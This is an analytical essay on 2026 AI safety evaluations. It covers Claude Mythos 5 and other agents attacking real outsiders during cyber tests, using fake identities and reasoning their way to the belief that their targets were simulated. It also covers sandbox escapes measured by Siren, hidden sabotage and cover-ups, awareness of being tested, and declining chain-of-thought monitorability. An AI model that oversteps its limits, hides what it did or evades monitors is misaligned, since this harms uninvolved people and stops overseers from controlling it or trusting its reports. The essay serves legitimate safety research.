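The task was also hard, and mistakes in the prompt sometimes made it harder. In a number of runs, an agent wrongly believed that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. The agent in the earlier worked example takes the illicit route in the same situation. However, some agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so correcting the prompts would not have kept every agent in scope. These agents may also have been stuck, since a solvable task can look impossible to the agent attempting it.

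The other two causes were the institute's own choices. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the trouble in the British test began, OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations on 23 July.

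Nobody told the agents to leave outsiders alone or not to manipulate people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

### Telling the model the truth

In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Its researchers returned to the question in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They replayed the most serious run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. A simulator with no internet connection generated the responses to the model's actions, so the replay could not affect anyone.

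The experiment used the summaries that long-running agents rely on for memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software around it periodically replaces the full history with a summary. In the original run, the summary referred to real people as "personas". An agent can treat a guess in such a summary as an established fact, because it no longer has the full history. The researchers replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. For example, they specified that one account was much older than the exercise, that the agent had found the project through a keyword search, that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people.

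The researchers tested nine versions of the summary, with 0 to 16 clarifications, and ran each version 25 times. In each run, Mythos 5 resumed the task for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer correctly more often than not. But its rate of attack did not fall as the clarifications increased. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every one of the 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended with an attempt to harm somebody.)

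They then added a section to the summary that ordered the agent not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done to them. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 30 per cent). The summary now contradicted itself, because it still listed the attack among the agent's next steps. Operators would also normally put such an order in the main instructions, where it might have more effect. Even so, the order reduced attacks far more than the facts had. One of the 16 clarifications had already stated that the maintainers were out of scope, but it made no visible difference until they added the direct order.

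Other models did this too. Of the seven models in the main comparison, six often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions. The question about harm may have prompted the other models to think of a danger they would not otherwise have considered.

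### Did it know?

In the original run, Mythos 5 would probably have said that the maintainer was simulated, because it tended to say so before the researchers added their clarifications. In that sense, it did not know the maintainer was real. But the replays indicate that correcting its stated belief would not have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured whatever conclusion would let it carry on. They collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project had a file containing instructions for Claude, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers. But many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. Mythos 5 also sometimes treated the year, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although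 it was the correct year.

Another of the model's arguments was circular and used a sound moral rule to justify what the rule forbids. The model reasoned that a responsible test would never require an attack on a real stranger, so the person it was attacking could not be one.

Every bad argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which they treat as a sign of bias. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and we would expect bad arguments to mostly support the wrong answer even if the model were only careless.

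A better test tracked Mythos 5's answers over time. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had spent on the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the new evidence mostly pointed the other way. Another model judged whether anything Mythos 5 had seen during each run connected the maintainer with the exercise. The new evidence pointed against a connection in 18 runs, pointed neither way in six, and supported a connection in only one.

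Language models tend to continue a text in a way that fits what came before, and after 40 turns of attacking somebody, the account that fits best is one in which the attack is allowed. The model could therefore have settled on that account without wanting to deceive itself. Whatever the mechanism, an operator can't rely on such an agent to notice during a long task that it has made a mistake about its targets.

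The replays were simulations, so a model that detected this would have been right to say that no real person was involved. Mythos 5 considered in only 9 per cent of the replays whether the responses to its actions were simulated, so suspicion of a simulation probably does not explain its behaviour. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, out of their main replay results because it suspected a simulation too often.

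Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's study and examined all nine Mythos 5 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". This was harsher than its first judgement of a similar set of incidents in its own tests.

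### The incidents at Irregular

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations built by an outside company, Irregular. A fourth came to light in August. In all four, the testers told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. These models therefore had much more reason than the agents in the British test to believe they were in a simulation. They also had less guidance about scope, since no prompt stated which systems they could attack.

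| Model | What it did | What it said about the target | How it responded to better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | It was simulated | Continued until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | It was part of a copy of the entire internet | Stopped when it realised the truth, but continued in most reruns |
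| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records | It was real, but part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when there were signs that it had no authorisation |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth | Not yet studied in the same depth |

The Opus 4.7 case is the closest of the four to an ordinary misunderstanding, because the company happened to share a name with the fictional target. The model was reckless not to check, but it paid attention to evidence about permission. By contrast, when Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated.

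Anthropic first thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in September. In its later assessment, it accepted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm.

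Part of the evidence for Anthropic's explanation comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of one of the original agent's actions, without the history that led up to it. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to conclude that the system was real. The comparison is imperfect, because the copies also hadn't seen the false statement that there was no internet access. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it sounded.

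The two organisations differ over where the bias came from. Järviniemi and colleagues, who had no access to the training process, suggest that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions because they finish more tasks. Anthropic, which had access, found biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training tasks do not directly reward biased reasoning, and it has not found a single root cause.

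Biased reasoning also weakens one of the main safeguards, monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Anthropic tested whether such a monitor, run after the fact, would have flagged the three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it, too, to treat the environment as simulated. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5, however, would have blocked all three incidents, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

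The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the Opus 4.6 case. The model had broken into real systems in January, and nobody at the company knew for about seven months. A wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

### Were these failures of containment?

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had run these agents without restricting their network access. Once he knew that the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". On this view, the attacks happened because people failed to restrict the agents, and we can learn little about AI from them.

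Willison is right about the immediate cause, because an agent with no route to the internet can't harass a software maintainer. Anthropic says its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. UK AISI accepts in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves.

The objection also counts against part of the argument about the capability-control gap. If the attacks were unsurprising, the operators could have predicted attacks like these and closed the route beforehand. They didn't need to foresee the fake identities to see that a hacking agent with open internet access might attack outsiders. The British incident is therefore evidence that competent operators failed to control an agent, but not that the failure was inevitable.

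Whether an agent goes out of bounds also depends a good deal on the model. Containment was the same for all seven models, which had open internet access and no classifiers, yet Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than the others. Chance or the material that earlier agents left behind may explain some of this difference, but AISI later found a similar pattern in a larger set of simulated tests.

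Sealing the environment is also more practical in tests than in real use, because many useful agents need network connections. Once agents are connected, their good behaviour has to provide some of the protection that isolation provides in a test.

### Did models told to hack simply hack?

The agents were doing a hacking exercise under instructions to keep trying. Deception is normal in many security exercises, in which professionals send fake emails to a client's staff with the client's permission. An agent that had learned from accounts of such work might reasonably regard invented identities as another method. A hacker discovered during an exercise would also try to make earlier posts look harmless, so the agent's attempt to do this is less incriminating than it seems.

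This objection explains a lot of the behaviour in the replays, most of which depended on the absence of a direct order not to attack. Giving that order reduced the attacks from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25. The objection also fits Anthropic's view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The agents' task limited what they could attack. In the most serious run, it specified three connected networks as targets and listed some internal systems that the agent had to leave alone. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, with the same general instructions to persist. Being told to attack particular networks did not authorize an agent to attack others if the targets proved too difficult.

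The three attacks that followed an explicit prohibition are even harder to explain under this objection, though three runs with a contradictory summary are limited evidence. The same kind of reasoning has appeared outside hacking. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing during a business simulation after earlier describing the practice as unethical. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity tasks and make no claim about how often this happens elsewhere.

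### Why did newer models behave better?

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the original incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5 never did. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, whereas the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

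Anthropic's September tests showed a smaller improvement. In a simulation of the company's own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The gap between 0.3 and 30 per cent for the same model shows how much these rates depend on the scenario and on what the testers count. In Anthropic's tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

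XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the two organisations over what caused the improvement. Anthropic attributes it to better training. It has changed its reinforcement learning tasks and added more that teach alignment, and it found that the added tasks reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

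AISI's researchers are not confident that the models are better aligned. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, and a model with that suspicion usually did not attack, so the improvement could come from models recognising the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs.

Both explanations may be true, since the training that teaches a model to respect limits could also teach it to recognise when testers are checking whether it does. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that its training reduces biased reasoning, but it does not establish how the models would act if they did not suspect a test. To find out, testers would need scenarios that the newer models take for ordinary work as readily as Mythos 5 did.

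## Can a better-behaved model be more dangerous?

Training may have made the newer Claude models better behaved without making them safer to use. Anthropic made this argument in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, mainly for defensive security work. In the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin", but judged that it probably also carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

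Alignment-related risk is the risk that a model takes harmful actions its developers did not want. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. The greatest risk so far can still be small. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### The skilled mountain guide

Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the expert for harder climbs, the expert can take them to more remote places, and the added danger can outweigh the expert's greater care.

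Anthropic gave three reasons why this applies to AI. A more capable model can do more damage when it acts badly. It often finishes tasks in ways an ordinary user would not expect, so a quick look at its work reveals less. And because it usually works well, people give it more access and supervise it less. Engineers at Anthropic have since made the same point about agents in general, writing that capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

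People don't have to give the model extra access and lighter supervision, just as the guide's clients could have hired the expert for the easy climb. But greater skill adds some risk even if people use the model exactly as before, because a sandbox that contained a weaker model may not contain a stronger one.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, call the comparison with a guide faulty. They object that it assumes a client who accepts the risk, when most people are more like passengers on a plane whose engine is AI. They are right about consent, since Hugging Face and the software maintainer in the British test had not agreed to the risk. But their objection does not refute Anthropic's reasoning about skill and exposure, and air travel is a more hopeful comparison than it first seems. Airlines carry many times more passengers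 than they did in the early 1970s, yet fewer people die in airline crashes each year, which shows that a failure rate can fall fast enough to outweigh growth in use.

### The incidents behind the argument

Anthropic's worry came from watching early versions of Mythos Preview at work. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model escaped and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its escape on several public websites without being asked.

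Other incidents began with ordinary requests. When a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It also published internal code that a colleague wanted kept private. In rare cases, it broke a rule, apparently knew it had, and tried to hide this.

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during its own use of the model. Nearly all involved early versions that had not yet received some of the most effective training. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its tasks and had no hidden goal. It found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none in the final version of the model.

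Anthropic did not know how risky the early versions of Mythos Preview were when its staff began using them. Its automated tests did not closely resemble long sessions on networked computers, where the problems occurred. On tests designed to isolate what a model chooses to do, every version the company used looked safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

But Mythos Preview was not better behaved in every respect. When testers at the AI Security Institute gave it a history in which it had already begun to sabotage its task, it continued about twice as often as earlier models, usually in secret. Redwood Research also questioned Anthropic's confidence that its assessment would have detected a model that consistently pursued the wrong goals. The added risk may therefore come partly from bad tendencies that the average scores did not show, as well as from greater skill.

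Good behavior on average guarantees little, as the next model in the series shows. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, roughly equal to Opus 4.8, and better aligned than every other earlier Claude model. Weeks later, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in the British test. In September, after the summer's incidents had come to light, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

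### Expected harm

A simple formula separates the parts of the argument:

expected harm = number of runs × chance of a harmful unsanctioned action × chance it is not stopped × harm if it succeeds

Better alignment directly reduces only the chance of a harmful unsanctioned action. In this example, all the numbers are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
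| Chance of a harmful unsanctioned action | 10% | 1% |
| Chance it is not stopped | 10% | 20% |
| Harm if it succeeds | 1 | 10 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 200 |

The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often per run, yet its expected harm is 20 times as great. To bring the expected harm back down to 10, its failure rate would have to fall to 10 ÷ (10,000 × 0.2 × 10) = 0.0005, or one run in 2,000. A tester would need about 6,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low.

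Someone who has to choose between the two models might object that the comparison blames the newer model for its popularity. If people ran the older model 10,000 times instead, its expected harm would be 100. The newer model would still be worse, but only by a factor of two, and a failure rate of 0.5 per cent would be enough to break even. This is the right comparison if the work will be done anyway. But if people hand over the work because the newer model is so good, the extra runs are part of its effect on the world. (They also do useful work, which the formula doesn't count.)

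The assumption that a newer model is harder to stop is plausible but uncertain. An early version of Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor. But Anthropic considered the released model only somewhat better at evading safeguards, and the company had improved its monitoring in the meantime. The tenfold rise in harm is even more of a guess, because there is no common unit for measuring the harm from a deleted database and a break-in at another company.

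### What the averages leave out

The formula multiplies averages, which can mislead when many copies of one model fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies a day and an average of 1 per cent misbehave, causing 100 failures a day. If the failures are independent, the daily number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130, and staff who can deal with 150 will stop them all.

Now suppose the copies share a flaw that makes all of them fail on one day in 100 and none on the other days. The average is still 100 failures a day, but on the bad day staff stop 150 and 9,850 get through. The chance that a failure gets through has risen from almost zero to 98.5 per cent, although the model's average failure rate and the number of staff are the same.

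Copies of a model share the same weights, so they may well make the same judgements. When Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could attack the Firefox browser, almost every successful run relied on the same two weaknesses, even when the runs had different starting points. This is evidence about skill rather than misbehaviour, and those two weaknesses may have been the best ones available. One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single correction can repair every copy.

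Agents can also learn bad methods from one another, as they did on the message board before the Hugging Face attack. If each agent that goes out of bounds leads an average of r others to do so, and r is less than 1, then:

total failures = initial failures ÷ (1 − r)

With 100 initial failures, the total is 200 if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the behaviour can keep spreading until somebody stops it or no agents are left to recruit. A tester who ran each agent alone would measure only the initial failures.

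Rare, extreme harms are the hardest to estimate from past failures. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 failures do 1 unit of harm each and the remaining one does 9,001. The average is 10, but a company that has seen 100 failures has about a 90 per cent chance of having seen only mild ones, in which case it would estimate the average at 1. Even the correct average does not distinguish many small accidents that people can repair from one disaster that they cannot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

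A failure rate also depends on which runs are counted. The four break-ins during Irregular's tests amount to one in 120 million of the transcripts that Anthropic searched. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage of the search picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, mainly because they showed signs of internet access. Among those, the rate is one in 2.3 million, about 50 times as high.

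### Did Mythos 5.2 improve enough?

The best evidence against Anthropic's argument comes from its own later models. Pogorelec (2026) reported on the model's release in November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

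These figures probably come from Siren, an evaluation described two weeks later in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives an agent a routine task and places something that would help outside the agent's sandbox. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), this bait may be a file, a password or an imitation internet service. The instructions may hint that the agent should search widely or hurry, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside. The whole test runs inside a second, stronger sandbox, and the models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

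Siren measures how often an agent reaches outside the sandbox separately from how often it uses what is there, and it also counts the uses that had no reasonable justification. The 3.1 per cent appears to cover all use, justified or not. Unjustified use fell from 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 to 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1, and then to between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But Faisal (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that these newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios.

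Expected harm would rise despite a thirteenfold fall in the failure rate only if the other three factors together grew more than thirteenfold. If use tripled and both the chance of going unstopped and the harm doubled, they would grow twelvefold and almost cancel the improvement. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this, but there are signs of growth. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, offered to all users with stricter safeguards. Fable 5.2 is up to 30 per cent faster than its predecessor, and cheaper. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities.

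A thirteenfold rise in the other factors would be a lot in the five months or so between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If the test results carry over to real use, Mythos 5.2 is probably the safer model, despite being more capable. It compares less favourably with Opus 5.5, because the two models' failure rates are almost the same but Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of a set of known vulnerabilities, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. An operator who replaced Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.2 would get a more skilled agent with almost no improvement in restraint, which is the situation Anthropic warned about in April.

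Operators can also reduce the failure rate. The models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often when Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on each action. With all of these measures, unjustified use fell to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models tested. Mythos 5 with these protections did better than any of the newer models without them. This result may overstate how well the measures work, because Anthropic also used Siren to tune the automatic check. The company warns that the rates do not apply directly to real use and that operators still have to repair their sandboxes.

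### What if the model suspected a test?

All of this assumes that a model behaves in real work as it does in Siren. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be lower than its rate in real work. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misused anything when it suspected a test, so all the failures came from the other runs. The share of runs in which it suspected a test is invented in this table.

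| Share of runs in which the model was suspicious | Failure rate when it was not suspicious |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |

If the model was suspicious half the time, most of the improvement over Mythos 5 would remain. If it was suspicious 90 per cent of the time, nearly all of the improvement could disappear, because its rate when not suspicious would be close to the 39 per cent measured for Mythos 5.

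Suspicion can also have the opposite effect. A model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid, as the newer models may have done in Anthropic's September simulations. The measured rate would then be too high. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size for Mythos 5.2, although its own audit found that awareness of testing influenced this model's choices more often than those of other recent Claude models.

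Testers could estimate the effect by running the same scenarios with the model's suspicion suppressed. Anthropic did something similar with an early version of Mythos Preview by altering the model's internal activity during part of its behavioural audit, though the alteration might also change the model's behaviour in other ways. If the newer models still left the bait alone, testers would have much better reason to think that they would do so in real work.

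## Is control keeping pace with capability?

Monitoring is probably not keeping pace with the most capable agents, though some other safeguards have improved. There is still no common scale for measuring capability and control, but we can see how fast each is changing, and a few experiments test an agent directly against a safeguard.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

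P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1 (an invented value), the agent has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a 30-minute task and a 20 per cent chance of finishing an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they can do. Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks close to that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

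Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but this estimate was very uncertain (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had too few hard tasks. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

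*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's updated results, published in November and based on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This matches an earlier extrapolation from METR's data, described in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, that models would be able to complete week-long tasks by late 2026.

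AISI measures hacking ability in a similar way, grading cyber tasks by the experience a person would need and estimating how long an expert would take on each. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. Models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

| What was measured | Time for task length to double |
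|---|---|
| METR's tasks, from 2019 | 6.5 months |
| METR's tasks, from 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR's tasks, November 2026 update | 3.6 months |
| AISI's cyber tasks, December 2025 | About 8 months |

METR published the first two figures in January 2026. The cyber estimate predates every model involved in the July incidents, so it may understate the current pace.

These doubling times look more precise than they are. In January, only five of METR's 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and most of the times in the new set are also estimates. Equal multiples of task length also do not always represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier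 than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth required little gain in ability, but this criticism does not apply to the recent growth, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling beyond 30 minutes.

### Do agents do as well on real work?

AI models do much worse on real work than METR's trend implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the time horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam discusses the objection that part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. Anthropic had not published comparable data. Hong (2026), in *How good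 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a shortfall when the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Agents do best where a computer can check the answer, because such tasks are the easiest to train on. Reinforcement learning gets less feedback when success is hard to define or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, but its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

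Cyber agents give less reason for comfort than most other agents because their success is easy to check. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent either retrieves the flag or it doesn't, so developers can train hacking skill in much the same way as skill at maths. Supervising an agent takes more judgement, since someone has to decide whether an odd step is a clever solution or the start of an attack, or devise a test to tell them apart. If AI keeps improving faster at work that is easy to check, it will get better at breaking through safeguards sooner than at designing them.

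### Can monitors still catch a capable agent?

AISI uses the term "monitorability" for the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving. The monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions, chain of thought, or both.

Readable chains of thought matter because an agent's work can look innocent even when its reasoning reveals a problem. AISI tested this with models whose history already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning disagreed with what it presented to the user in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that saw only the presented work could easily have missed these cases.

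In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from several rival companies and AISI, described readable reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* was more reassuring. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability much. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could also match a larger one while being easier to monitor. OpenAI called the extra computation this required a "monitorability tax".

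AISI was less optimistic. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might decline. They expected its foundations to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, AISI had tested new models itself, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider audience, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures.

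| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest sandbox that succeeded without an alert | Less than 15% | 45% (Mythos 5.2), 32% (a newer, unnamed model) |

The maths result weakens the main reason for trusting chains of thought, which is that a model that has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem will also have to write out a complicated plan for misbehaving. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor has less to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI does not know how often models leave content out without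 being told to.

In the sandbox test, the monitor could see an agent's actions but not what it wrote to itself. The figures measure capability because they exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which reflect propensity. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs and escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of the rest, or about 16 per cent of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

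Developers have found similar problems. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning was still transparent during these attempts, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

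The sandbox test comes closest to measuring capability and control on a common scale, because its single percentage reflects both the agent's skill and the monitor's. On that measure, control has lost ground. Resistance to jailbreaks has improved, however. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. These safeguards also mainly stop people from misusing a model, and a model that refuses a criminal's request may still exceed the scope of a legitimate one.

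### What changes when a model suspects a test?

In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such frequent evaluation awareness makes it harder to learn from tests how the model behaves elsewhere.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. An AI investigator read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected with a particular choice. cheema reports that the connection was strong enough to count in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The two percentages for Mythos 5.2 come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't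 show how often it noticed a test and ignored it.

Developers want a model to be aware of tests without being affected by them, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, which says the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed. The aim is sensible, since a capable model will often recognise a test, and training it not to say so would only remove useful evidence. But testers can confirm invariance only by comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it does not, and at a suspicion rate of 96 per cent, there are very few runs without suspicion.

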